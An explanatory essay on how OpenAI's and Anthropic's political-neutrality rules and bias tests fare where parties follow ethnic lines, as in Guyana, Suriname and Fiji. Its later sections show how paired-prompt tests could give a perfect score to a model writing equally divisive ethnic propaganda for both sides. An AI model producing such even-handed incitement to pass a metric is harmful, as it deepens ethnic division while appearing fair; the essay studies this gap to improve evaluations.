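# Political neutrality for AI assistants where parties follow ethnic lines

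## What ethnic parties and ethnic voting are

In some democracies, a person's ethnic group strongly predicts which party they vote for. This is true, to differing degrees, of Guyana, Trinidad and Tobago, Suriname, Fiji and Malaysia. The makers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude want their products to practise party balance, which means treating competing parties, or the views they stand for, with equal care, depth and respect. This aim is less clear when many people see a party as standing for an ethnic group as well as for policies than when parties stand for policies alone.

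Suppose a user in Georgetown, Guyana, asks an assistant to compare the country's two traditional main parties, the People's Progressive Party (PPP) and the People's National Congress (PNC). Most PPP voters have been of Indian descent and most PNC voters of African descent. The assistant replies with two paragraphs of equal length that never mention ethnicity. Each covers one party's history, its economic policy and a common criticism of it. Critics accuse the PPP of steering contracts and jobs to its supporters, and the PNC of having held power for years through rigged elections.

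A reader of Indian descent may take "its supporters" to mean "Indians" and see a charge that her community lives off the state. She may also think the complaint about contracts is far less serious than years of stolen elections. A reader of African descent may take the line about rigging as a charge against Black Guyanese, and think "steering jobs to its supporters" understates being shut out of work because of race. Both readers may see a judgment on their own people in a reply that is balanced in length and number of criticisms.

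In *Ethnicity and Development* (1996), the political scientist Ralph Premdas wrote that citizens of multi-ethnic states carry "ethnic maps" in their heads, which they use to identify friends and rivals and to judge projects, programmes and governments. He made the strong claim that a citizen's highest loyalty is to the ethnic community and not to the state. How far these maps determine votes varies a good deal from place to place.

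### A party's appeal and a party's voters

Scholars use the phrase "ethnic party" in two ways, so calling both Guyanese parties "ethnic parties" is ambiguous. Kanchan Chandra's *Why Ethnic Parties Succeed*, a study of India, defines an ethnic party by what it tells voters. Such a party openly presents itself as the champion of one ethnic category or set of categories, excludes others from that appeal, and makes the appeal central to its campaign. "Ethnic" here covers any category that people inherit, including race, language, caste, tribe and religion.

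A party can court several groups and still count as ethnic under this definition if it excludes others. In 1985, a Bolivian party sought the votes of the Quechua, the Aymara and several other peoples under the label "indigenous". It was still an ethnic party because it left out non-indigenous Bolivians. Malaysia's National Front, a coalition with Malay, Chinese and Indian member parties, counts as multiethnic in 1995 because ethnicity was central to its appeal but it excluded none of the main groups. Chandra calls a party nonethnic if it takes up some ethnic demands without building its platform on them. She classifies parties by the issues they stress at rallies, the policies they propose and how they promise to share out resources. The label holds only for a period, since a party can redefine its target group or drop ethnic appeals by the next election.

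Donald Horowitz, whose 1985 book *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* shaped much of this field, instead identified ethnic parties by how their support is distributed among ethnic groups. According to Chandra, he reasoned that a party must serve the group that supplies most of its votes or lose those votes, so its conduct depends on who votes for it. Chandra rejects this test because she wants to explain how parties win their group's support, and she can't do that with a definition that assumes they already have it.

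Her definition also suits anyone who has to describe parties to the public. If an assistant calls a party ethnic only because of who votes for it, it attributes to the party a message that the party may never have sent and that its leaders would probably deny. But the definition is harder to apply when politicians appeal to a group in code. A party may publish an inclusive manifesto while its candidates hint at something different in the villages, and someone then has to judge what they meant.

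Ethnic voting is a pattern in which a voter's ethnic group strongly predicts which party they choose, whatever the party says about itself. It can exist without any ethnic party. John Huber, in *Measuring Ethnic Voting*, gives the example of Bangladesh, where 89% of Hindus in a 1999 survey backed the Awami League. The League also had the support of 45% of Muslims, more than any other party had. It was not a Hindu party, but a pollster who knew that a voter was Hindu could predict their vote with some confidence.

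Ethnic voting also does not require dislike of other groups. Chandra argues that where the state controls most jobs and services, and politicians have discretion over who gets them, voters count how many of their own people each party has promoted and consider whether their group is large enough to carry that party to victory or influence. A voter who reasons this way may simply expect, perhaps rightly, that a politician from her own group is more likely to answer her letter.

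### How fixed votes become permanent exclusion

Horowitz's theory concerns severely divided societies, which he defines in *Ethnic Power Sharing* (2014) as places where inherited divisions matter more in politics than alternatives such as class, where a few groups contend for control of the central government, and where those groups have a history of antipathy. Group membership in such a society offers security, trust and mutual help, and politicians find it easier to organise a party within a group than across several. If each group then votes for its own party, the result is a census election, one whose outcome largely reflects the relative sizes of the ethnic groups.

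Horowitz argues in *Community Conflict*, a paper written with Northern Ireland in mind, that politicians don't court the other group because one who makes concessions to it will usually lose more of his own followers than he could gain from it. If voters come to think that Party A is selling out Group A, a rival, Party A1, can present itself as the group's truer defender and take Party A's place. Party A therefore has a reason to harden its position even before such a rival exists. Competition in which parties seeking the same group's votes make ever stronger ethnic demands is called outbidding.

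The same paper uses a numerical example to show how ethnic voting can exclude a minority from government. Group A is 60% of the population and Group B is 40%. Each group has one party, and each constituency elects one member. Party A has a majority in 60% of the constituencies, so it wins 60% of the seats and forms the government. It wins again at the next election because nobody has changed sides. Group B is now a permanent minority. Its party cannot expect to win office because the group is too small and few outsiders vote for the party.

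The obvious electoral reforms would do little for Group B. Proportional representation, which gives each party seats in line with its votes, would leave Party B with 40% of the seats and still in opposition. If Group A's vote split between two parties with 30% each, Party B might win most of the seats in three-way contests, but then a minority would govern the majority. Group B can be excluded without any fraud. Horowitz (1993), in *Democracy in Divided Societies*, observes that in such a country "the procedure can be impeccable and the exclusion complete."

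Exclusion can also be partial. In another of Horowitz's cases, one group makes up about half the population and splits its vote two to one between two parties. The larger party, with about a third of all votes, forms and dominates a coalition with one party from each of the other groups. Every group is represented in government, but policy leans towards the largest. Horowitz saw something like this in Malaysia and thought it left the other groups frustrated without driving them to revolt.

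He also noticed that people in divided societies tend to confuse exclusion from the government with exclusion from the community. That partly explains the two readers in Georgetown. If holding office shows whose country it is, a paragraph on how a party won or used office is also partly about who belongs there.

The whole account rests on the premise that votes do not move between groups. Outbidding also requires that each person have only one identity that matters in politics, a premise Chandra disputes in a later article on India. She argues that where institutions allow several identities to matter at once, outbidding can reverse, and ethnic parties can even help sustain a democracy. Scholars also disagree about whether the remedy is to guarantee groups a share of power or to reward politicians who win votes across groups.

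### Measuring how closely votes follow groups

Huber offers two ways to measure how closely votes follow ethnic lines. The first is how united each group's vote is, which shows how well a person's group predicts their party. The second is how ethnically mixed each party's support is, which shows how well a person's party predicts their group.

How well a person's ethnic group predicts their vote can differ from how well their vote predicts their group. Flemish and French speakers in Belgium each spread their votes over several parties, but those parties draw almost nobody from the other language group. A Belgian's vote therefore identifies their language almost for certain, but knowing their language only narrows down which party they chose. In South Africa at the time of the surveys, several ethnic groups voted almost entirely for the African National Congress, so group predicted party very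 well but party predicted group rather badly.

To put numbers on this, Huber defines an "electoral distance" between any two groups *i* and *j*. If *V*ᵢₖ is the share of group *i* that votes for party *k*, the distance is

√( ½ Σₖ (*V*ᵢₖ − *V*ⱼₖ)² ).

The distance between two ethnic groups is 0 when they divide their votes identically, and 1 when each votes entirely for a single party that gets no votes from the other. The same formula, applied to the ethnic make-up of two parties' supporters, gives the distance between the parties. Huber weights each kind of distance by size in two ways, which produces four measures. One weighting gives an index that rises as the number of groups or parties grows, and the other gives an index that is highest when there are two opposed blocs of equal size.

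In a hypothetical country with two parties, P and Q, everyone votes for one or the other.

| Group | Share of all voters | Share of the group voting for P | Contribution to P's total | Share of P's voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 85% | 38.25 points | 76.9% |
| B | 35% | 10% | 3.50 points | 7.0% |
| Others | 20% | 40% | 8.00 points | 16.1% |
| All | 100% | | 49.75 points | 100% |

When a newspaper or an assistant refers to "P's supporters", most people in this country will take that to mean members of A. They have reason to, since 85% of A votes for P and about 77% of P's voters belong to A. But guessing that a particular P voter belongs to A will be wrong nearly one time in four. Guessing that a Q voter belongs to B will be wrong more than one time in three, since about 63% of Q's voters do. A sentence that begins "A voters want" also misdescribes the 15% of A who chose Q.

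By Huber's formula, the electoral distance between groups A and B is 0.75, and the distance between the two parties is 0.60. It is easier to predict a voter's party from their group than the reverse, mainly because the "others" split between the two parties.

The election is also less of a census than it looks. The larger group supports P, but P loses by 49.75% to 50.25%. If 42% of the others had voted for P instead of 40%, P would have won. The table doesn't show whether P is an ethnic party in Chandra's sense, because that depends on what P said in the campaign.

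So an assistant can make two different mistakes. It can write about P as if nobody will hear A, or it can write as if P and A were the same thing. An assistant that avoids one mistake can still make the other.

Countries vary widely on these measures. Huber computed them for 43 countries from surveys taken between 1995 and 2006. He found that countries with more proportional electoral systems had less ethnic voting on all four measures, although one of the four estimates was too imprecise to provide much evidence. Many scholars had assumed the opposite, because proportional representation allows even a small group to have its own party.

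His explanation is that easy entry also lets in parties that compete on other issues, and allows several parties to divide one group between them. In Spain in 2004, only about half of Catalan voters backed either of the two Catalan parties.

The finding is an average, and Huber does not claim that the electoral system causes the difference. Belgium has proportional representation, yet its parties hardly ever cross the language line. His list of countries without proportional representation omits Malaysia, Trinidad and Tobago, and Fiji. More recent work also casts some doubt on the role of electoral rules. *Coethnics Covote in Africa* (Müller-Crepon and Bormann, 2026) compared pairs of survey respondents in 28 African countries. Sharing a mother tongue raised the chance that a pair intended to vote alike by 17 percentage points, after controlling for other things they had in common, such as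 region and education. This effect was at least four times that of any other social division examined, and electoral institutions did not substantially change it.

Seventeen points is a large effect, but it is far smaller than it would be if the election were simply an ethnic census. In the invented country, two members of A vote alike about 75% of the time, while a member of A and a member of B do so only 22% of the time.

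### Groups and their political weight change

All these calculations take the list of groups as given, which most scholars of ethnicity would object to. *How Context Mediates the Effects of Electoral Institutions* (Mozaffar 2004) summarises the constructivist view that people form ethnic groups and identities in the course of social, economic and political life. Politicians mobilise only some of a society's divisions, and only some of those become divisions between parties.

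The categories are also less definite than their names suggest. Chandra notes that "Yoruba" in Nigeria combines several smaller peoples who could count as separate groups. Premdas describes many kinds of mixed ancestry in Guyana, where neighbours soon assign everyone to one of a few recognised types.

A group's political weight can also change quickly. Horowitz describes how a Zambian opposition movement won the 1991 election with support from nearly every major group, but Bemba and Lozi leaders were breaking away from it little more than a year later. The differences between the groups had existed all along, but they began to matter once there were offices to share out. An assistant that describes "the Bemba vote" or "the Indian vote" as permanent is relying on a pattern that may be gone by the next election.

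### Five countries

Guyana comes closest to the two-group model, with one traditional party built around voters of Indian descent and another around voters of African descent, although neither group is now a majority. In Trinidad and Tobago the same two groups are nearly equal in size, and there is also a large mixed population. Suriname has at least four sizeable groups (Hindustanis, Creoles, Maroons and Javanese) and several parties that each began by representing one of them, and it has long been governed by coalitions. In Fiji the indigenous iTaukei outnumber the descendants of Indian labourers, and politicians still argue over whether the word "Fijian" covers both. In Malaysia several parties compete for the votes of the Malay majority, so outbidding is a more immediate danger there than in a country where each group has one party.

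## What AI companies' written rules ask for, and what they assume about parties

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both publish accounts of how they want their assistants to handle politics. OpenAI's is in its *Model Spec* (2025), a set of instructions to its models. The political rules there cover views, arguments and opinions. Other rules in the document forbid an assistant to base preferences between people on protected traits such as race and religion. When a party's name brings an ethnic group to mind, both kinds of rule can apply to the same sentence.

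OpenAI has revised the text of 27 October 2025 at least three times. Its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the political rules in the revisions of December 2025 and August 2026, though both included small edits that the company did not itemise. A larger revision in October 2026 reorganised the document around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with an older one and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The 2025 clauses are therefore probably still a good guide to OpenAI's approach, but their exact wording may have changed.

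### How OpenAI ranks its rules

Every rule in the Model Spec has a rank. Nobody who uses or builds on the models can override a root rule. A user-level rule is a default that a user or developer can change with an explicit instruction, and a guideline gives way even to hints in the conversation. These are the rules that matter most for politics and ethnicity:

| Rule | Rank | What the assistant should do |
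|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Root | Show no preference based on protected traits when helping users decide, unless law or context requires it |
| Hateful content | Root | Write nothing that demeans a protected group |
| Targeted political manipulation | Root | Refuse to write content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group |
| Objective point of view | User | Describe significant views fairly, with the strongest arguments for each |
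| Any point of an opinion spectrum | User | Argue for one side if a user asks |
| No topic is off limits | Guideline | Discuss a subject even if it is sensitive or controversial |

Under the objectivity rule, the assistant should answer moral questions with relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, without taking a stance. The exceptions are fundamental human rights violations such as slavery, which it should plainly call wrong. When a topic has several perspectives, the assistant should "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support."

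OpenAI also counts selective emphasis, leaving out viewpoints and refusing to discuss controversial topics as ways of steering a user. By that standard, the reply to the user in Georgetown is less neutral than it looks, because its two equal paragraphs never mention ethnicity and so don't explain why Guyanese vote as they do.

The objectivity rule is hard to adapt to one country. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only explicit instructions can override the rule, and the company promises never to compromise it through its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT. Under the Model Spec, localisation of ChatGPT may not override anything ranked above a guideline, except to comply with the law. If the law requires the assistant to leave something out, it must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. So OpenAI could not release a Guyanese ChatGPT with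 a different standard of objectivity, and its models would have to apply the general rule well to Guyana.

Some evidence suggests that people outside OpenAI share these aims. The company asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible replies, and they agreed about 80% of the time with rankings a model had made from the Model Spec. Agreement was high on fairness and objectivity, but disagreement clustered in certain subjects, including political content. A worldwide average is also weak evidence of opinion in Suriname or Fiji. Models do not always follow the rules, either. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their makers' standards and found that one OpenAI model scored lower on avoiding political manipulation than it did overall.

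### Anthropic's standard

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets out the aim of even-handedness. Claude should help with requests from opposing political sides similarly well, treating their viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis" and without bias for or against any ideological position. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, the company also trains Claude to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing a political view so accurately that people who hold it accept the description.

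The American setting helps explain the emphasis on ideology. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its standard while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) described the company's goal as neither favouring nor disfavouring any particular ideology. Ethnic groups, however, are not defined by ideology, and members who trust the same party may disagree about almost everything else.

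That makes the Ideological Turing Test hard to apply to some parties. The leaders may present their party as one for the whole nation, while many of its voters value it as the protector of their community. A description that satisfies the leaders could leave out the main reason people vote for the party, and the leaders might consider one that satisfies those voters a smear.

### One sentence under two rules

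In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a classified ad for a roommate in Brooklyn. The assistant should leave out the exclusion if the user wants "no white people", but write the ad as asked if the user wants "no parents".

If the user wants the ad to say "no P voters" instead, the assistant can write it on a literal reading of OpenAI's list of protected groups. The list names race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability and ends with "etc.", but it does not name political affiliation. In the invented country from the previous section, this ad would turn away most members of group A and few members of group B, even though the assistant would refuse to write an ad that excluded group A by name.

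OpenAI tells its models to uphold fairness by considering relevant context and ignoring irrelevant details. In its example, a proof of Pythagoras' theorem should get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. An assistant cannot ignore a party's name in a question about that party. If the name also signals ethnicity, the assistant has to use it to identify the party but disregard it as a sign of ethnicity.

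The fairness rule's higher rank settles little here, because describing a party does not mean preferring one group of people. The assistant may also discuss differences between groups. OpenAI's example of a good reply to a question about American test scores includes a breakdown by ethnicity, and by the same reasoning an assistant can report how each ethnic group voted.

Campaign writing is harder. The assistant may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the audience is broad or unspecified. It may not write posts meant to stir up anti-government feeling among 18- to 25-year-olds in Britain. It also may not help with a request to turn "Indian voters" against the current administration. In India that phrase covers the whole electorate, but in Guyana or Trinidad it usually refers to one ethnic group.

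Two candidates for party P might ask for help with speeches. One plans to speak to a crowd almost entirely from group A, but asks only for a speech on why P deserves to win, which the assistant can write. The other wants to win over members of group B and asks for a speech that addresses their worries. That request names a demographic group, so the assistant should probably refuse. The rule therefore restricts the candidate who reaches out to another group more than the one who rallies the party's base. Supporters of the integration approach, which rewards politicians who win votes across groups, would want the opposite.

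OpenAI's examples suggest that the rule covers even honest appeals to a group, though one could argue that it forbids only manipulation. The sample refusal applies to any content "intended to influence a specific demographic group's political views". The company can reasonably defend this strictness, because an assistant that writes tailored messages for each ethnic group could do great damage in a divided society, and it cannot easily tell outreach from manipulation. The assistant can still help the second candidate write a speech for the whole country. The ban is probably wise, but it burdens some candidates more than others.

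These rules most restrict ethnic parties in Chandra's sense, because a campaign speech true to such a party's platform would have to address its chosen group. If the assistant refuses to write that speech but writes one for a multiethnic rival, it treats the two parties unequally, but if it writes both, it breaks a root rule. The root rule takes priority, so OpenAI's assistant cannot give the two parties equal help with persuasion, although it can still describe both with equal care.

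### Parties differ over policies

Party balance depends on five assumptions about parties. The most basic is that parties disagree over policies, so an assistant can set out the arguments for each position. OpenAI's examples of political questions, which include taxes on the wealthy and limits on building height, fit this assumption well. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) promises objectivity on topics that involve "competing political, cultural, or ideological viewpoints".

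But a voter may back a party because she expects a politician from her own group to answer her letter. Chandra describes this kind of reasoning. If the main parties have similar manifestos, an outsider who carefully compares their tax plans will learn almost nothing about why this voter and her neighbours vote differently.

The companies could reasonably reply that her reason is an argument too. "This party will give people like us a fair share of government jobs" is a claim that others can test against hiring records. The rules don't confine an assistant to manifestos, and OpenAI's instruction to include social norms and cultural perspectives suggests looking beyond them. But the most persuasive argument for a party may be that the other group cannot be trusted with power. If an assistant states this argument at full strength, it comes close to demeaning a protected group, but if it softens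 the argument, it no longer presents the case as the party's voters would.

### Politics has two sides, or one spectrum

Anthropic's standard concerns "opposing" viewpoints. OpenAI lets users ask for perspectives from any point on an "opinion spectrum" and has sought feedback from organisations "across the political spectrum". This vocabulary suits countries where most people can place the parties on a line from left to right.

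It suits Suriname less well, because several parties there each began by representing a different ethnic group, and none is the natural opposite of another. An ethnic division may also have no centre. A Trinidadian's mixed descent does not make her opinions moderate, and she may not hold a position halfway between the two main parties.

OpenAI's objectivity rule largely avoids assuming that there are two sides. It requires the assistant to describe "significant views" and does not limit their number, so an assistant could apply it as written to four Surinamese parties. The assumption matters more in the tests, since Anthropic's method compares requests in opposing pairs.

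### Supporters choose their party and can leave it

OpenAI calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". People who form an opinion can change it, so a remark about a party's supporters is about people who chose to support it. The ranking of the rules reflects the same idea. Nobody can override the ban on demeaning a protected group, but a user can ask for insults about other characteristics. In one example, the assistant mocks a professor for being short and bald.

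A joke about how gullible a party's voters are would therefore seem acceptable. Where 85% of an ethnic group votes for that party, many people in the group will feel that the joke is about them.

The companies' best answer is that it would be worse for assistants to protect parties as they protect ethnic groups. Any government with an ethnic base could then dismiss questions about corruption as racism, and assistants would be ignoring the 15% of the group who vote for someone else.

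An assistant's criticism of a government is less likely to be read as criticism of an ethnic group if it says exactly who did what. An assistant can report, with evidence, that a minister gave contracts to companies owned by party members. If it instead writes that the government "rewards its supporters", many readers will take "supporters" to mean an ethnic group, as in the Georgetown example. The specific sentence is also more useful as criticism. But this approach works only when the evidence is specific. Complaints about favouritism often concern a general pattern in who gets hired, and an assistant cannot explain those without mentioning ethnicity.

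### Neutral words are available

On controversial topics, OpenAI wants the assistant to avoid "subjective terms unless quoting directly or citing specific sources". This works only if the people concerned regard some other term as neutral. The word "Fijian", for example, is disputed, so a writer who uses it without comment takes a side, perhaps without knowing it, and one who avoids it may seem to take the other.

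The exception for quotation helps here, because an assistant can explain who uses a word and what they mean by it. OpenAI also has a clause on cultural respect, under which an assistant presenting "less mainstream" cultural, religious or political traditions should give the proper context and represent the group respectfully. The example is a question about the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan. In the approved reply, the assistant mentions both the value communities see in jirgas and the criticism that some rulings conflict with human rights standards. In the rejected one, it recommends replacing jirgas with modern courts.

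An assistant could treat a dispute over a name in the same way if it had a paragraph, but even in a one-line answer about who won an election, it has to choose a name for the voters. It is also unclear whose mainstream OpenAI means by "less mainstream", since a council of chiefs may seem exotic in California and quite ordinary in Fiji.

### A view's support shows how much attention it deserves

The instruction to give attention according to "acceptance and evidential support" is sensible for many subjects, because it stops an assistant from giving a fringe theory as much space as a well-supported one. In a census election, though, acceptance mostly measures the size of each group.

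Suppose three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of a country, and each has its own view of a land dispute. If an assistant divides a 600-word reply in proportion to how many people accept each view, the views get 360, 180 and 60 words. The smallest group's view would get about three sentences year after year, because its share of the population hardly changes. A permanent minority would then get little space in the assistant's replies, as well as having little say in parliament.

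In a 600-word reply covering three ethnic groups with one view each, Anthropic's standard of equal depth would give each view 200 words. That is better for the smallest group, but the result depends on how the views are counted. If the largest group splits into two parties with slightly different positions, it gets half the reply instead of a third.

OpenAI can fairly object that attention isn't measured in words and that its rule also refers to evidence. If good records show that officials refused to hire members of a minority, the assistant should give that finding weight even if most of the country denies it. Considering evidence handles factual disputes reasonably well, but it cannot settle whether a group that arrived 150 years ago has the same claim to the land as one that was already there. On questions like that, the assistant can only go by how widely each view is accepted, and the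 rule doesn't specify whether that means accepted in the country, the region or the world.

### How far context can help

OpenAI's broadest answer to all these problems is that its assistant should pay attention to context. The company strengthened this part of its Model Spec in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that a new subsection explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. OpenAI also added a default on following relevant social norms, and it describes care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected. An assistant that recognises a question as Guyanese could explain the ethnic pattern, choose its criticisms more carefully and avoid phrases that local readers hear as accusations.

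This would improve many replies, but an assistant often has little context. OpenAI notes that the assistant can rely only on what it observes in the conversation and rarely knows the user's full situation. A student in Georgetown, for example, may paste the reply into a group chat that includes people of both Indian and African descent.

Knowing more about the user could also do harm. An assistant that infers users' ethnicity from earlier conversations might say less about rigged elections to users it takes to be of African descent, and less about patronage to those it takes to be of Indian descent. Each user might find the reply fair, but neighbours would get different accounts of the same history because of their ethnicity, which is hard to reconcile with the fairness rule. Two communities may also have different social norms about how to discuss the past, and the assistant would have to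 decide whose to follow.

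## How companies test for even-handedness, and what the tests would miss

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a test of how models handle politics, and both use an AI model to grade the answers. Anthropic's paired-prompt test sends a model two matching requests from opposing sides and compares the answers. OpenAI's test grades each answer separately against a list of faults. Both companies wrote their questions with American politics in mind.

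### Anthropic's paired-prompt test

Anthropic has reported on political bias in its models since February 2025. It first used a manual method, which it automated that November. The automated test has 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics across nine types of task. The tasks include arguing for a position, writing a persuasive essay, writing a funny story and evaluating the evidence.

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes to the test, describes the marking scheme. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers and judges whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. The pair passes if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5. The even-handedness score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

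The grader's criteria for helpfulness depend on the task. It judges explanations on accuracy, clarity and thoroughness, and arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, which includes "emotional resonance" and rhetorical devices.

Anthropic reports two other measures separately. The first is how often the model refuses to engage with a request. An answer with warnings or apologies doesn't count as a refusal if it does what the user asked. The second is how often the model's answers acknowledge opposing perspectives.

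In November 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Anthropic regarded these four as about equal. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

Scores have risen since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports an even-handedness score of 98.3% on a test of the same size, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Most of the gain came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

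In October 2026 Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot, an AI-run news site, examined that figure in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). It checked five Anthropic pages and found none that gave the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for the result. It then ran 36 mirror-prompt pairs of its own, and two AI judges from outside Anthropic passed Sonnet 5.5 on 35 or 36 of them and Haiku 5.5 on 34 or 35. These results are consistent with Anthropic's figure, but with so few pairs the true rate could be as low as 82%.

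Anthropic says that its 2025 test focused mainly on American politics and did not assess how models perform elsewhere, so a score of 99% on American topics is weak evidence about how a model would handle an election in Suriname. But Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes work for the American midterms "and other major elections around the world this year".

### How far the graders agree

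Anthropic also checked whether other AI graders would reach the same verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders doing a similar task agreed only 85% of the time.

The 92% agreement rate between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because most pairs pass, and two graders who usually answer "similarly helpful" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when graders agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for these two models was 0.55, which implies that they would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance.

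Anthropic found that GPT-5 was sometimes a more lenient grader than Claude. GPT-5 passed some pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer said little more than that the issue was complex, or one side got a clearly more persuasive answer.

In a divided country, the most useful result could be disagreement among human graders, such as when readers from one ethnic group pass a pair of answers and readers from another fail it. A consistent AI grader would give a single verdict, which would not reveal this split.

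### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. OpenAI took the topics from the platforms of the major US parties and from cultural issues such as gender roles and parenting. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly liberal question, a mildly conservative question, and an emotionally charged question from each side.

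The grader, a version of GPT-5, checks for five faults. The examples in the right-hand column are set in the invented country from the first section, where most of group A votes for party P and most of group B for party Q.

| Fault | What the grader looks for | Example in the invented country |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's political view | Putting a B voter's word "discrimination" in scare quotes |
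| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the user's charged language | Agreeing with an A voter that Q's people are "taking over" |
| Personal political expression | Stating a political opinion as the model's own | "P deserves to win" |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one legitimate view when the user did not ask for one side | Explaining why A backs P but not why B backs Q |
| Political refusal | Declining a political question without a valid reason under OpenAI's rules | Refusing to say how each group voted |

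Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The standard is strict enough that even OpenAI's reference answers do not score zero. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models showed more bias on strongly charged liberal questions than on strongly charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. But that total includes responses such as recipes and computer code. If 1% of responses were about politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses showed signs of bias.

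The company began testing in American English. It says early results show that the main kinds of bias are consistent across regions, "suggesting our evaluation framework generalizes globally." It names no region or language and gives no figures, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

Even if the early results hold up, they show only that models tend to go wrong in these five ways in other places too, not that these faults do the most damage there. The Georgetown reply, with its two equal paragraphs, would probably pass on all five counts. The grader couldn't see a problem in the phrase "its supporters" without knowing who Guyanese readers think those supporters are.

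### Swapping the parties also swaps the people

Suppose a tester copies Anthropic's design for the invented country. In one prompt, the tester requests an essay arguing that P should govern, and in a paired prompt, the same essay about Q. The model writes a noticeably warmer essay for P.

The tester can't tell what caused the difference, because most of P's voters belong to A and most of Q's to B. Changing the party's name also changed the people the essay brings to mind. The model may favour P's policies, or it may describe members of A more warmly than members of B. The second would be ethnic prejudice, which the companies treat as far more serious than a bias on tax policy.

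A tie is ambiguous too, because two biases can cancel out. A model that leans towards P's policies but writes less warmly about A could produce two essays of equal quality.

Writing more pairs of the same kind would not help, because party and ethnicity overlap in every swap of P for Q. American tests have a milder version of the problem, because race helps predict how Americans vote.

### Equal help with ethnic appeals

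Now suppose the tester adds a harsher pair. One prompt asks for a speech persuading A's voters to back P because a Q government would hand their jobs to B. The other asks for the mirror image. Under Anthropic's marking scheme, three possible models would probably fare as follows:

| What the model does with both requests | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Writes two equally frightening speeches | Passes | None |
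| Declines both | Probably passes, as the answers are equally unhelpful | Both answers count |
| Writes two speeches about jobs that leave out the threat from the other group | Passes if the speeches are equally good | Depends on how strictly the grader reads the request |

The first model looks best on these numbers. A model can get a perfect score while writing ethnic propaganda, as long as it writes it equally well for every side. Since emotional force counts towards quality, a pair of speeches may fail because one is calmer than the other, and making the calmer one more frightening would raise the score.

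Anthropic does not want this outcome. Its technical notes state that an unbiased model should always engage with political requests "as long as those requests are not harmful", and the character traits on which it has trained Claude include not producing rhetoric that could "sow division". A careful tester would presumably leave out the harsher pair. But then the even-handedness score would not measure how the model handles such requests, which are the main concern in the invented country.

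Anthropic's other tests include 300 election-related requests that broke its usage policy, and Mythos 5.1 responded acceptably to 99.67% of them. The examples Anthropic describes involve a deceptive phone call about polling places and a list of invented supporters, not ethnic appeals. Another test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, checks for stereotypes about traits such as race and age. It might describe a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old and ask who was forgetful, without giving enough information to tell. This test names groups but not parties, so both it and the paired prompts could miss a slur on "P's supporters".

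OpenAI's design handles the harsher pair better. Each answer is marked separately, so two bad speeches do not cancel out. A refusal counts against the model only if OpenAI's rules give no valid reason for it, and the ban on targeted political manipulation would be a valid reason. The weakness is that none of the five faults concerns people outside the conversation. Invalidation and escalation are about the user's own views, and the rule on asymmetric coverage does not apply when the user has asked for one side. If a user from group A asks for P's case, an answer that insults group B in measured language might lose no marks.

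### Equal speeches can have unequal effects

In the invented country, P narrowly loses with 49.75% of the vote. Suppose both frightening speeches circulate, and each adds 10 percentage points to its party's share of its own group's vote. P's share of A rises from 85% to 95%, and Q's share of B rises from 90% to 100%. Nobody else changes their vote.

P gains 4.5 percentage points of the total vote from A, which is 45% of voters, and loses 3.5 points from B, which is 35%, so it now wins with 50.75%. Equal help has changed the result in favour of the larger group. It has also raised the electoral distance between A and B from 0.75 to 0.95, making the election more like an ethnic census.

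Equal help with ordinary speeches can change who wins and still be fair, because a speech about schools, for example, can win votes in either group. When each speech works only on its own group, the bigger group gains more from the same amount of persuasion, however good the smaller group's speech is. Members of both groups also have to go on living beside neighbours they have learned to fear from these speeches.

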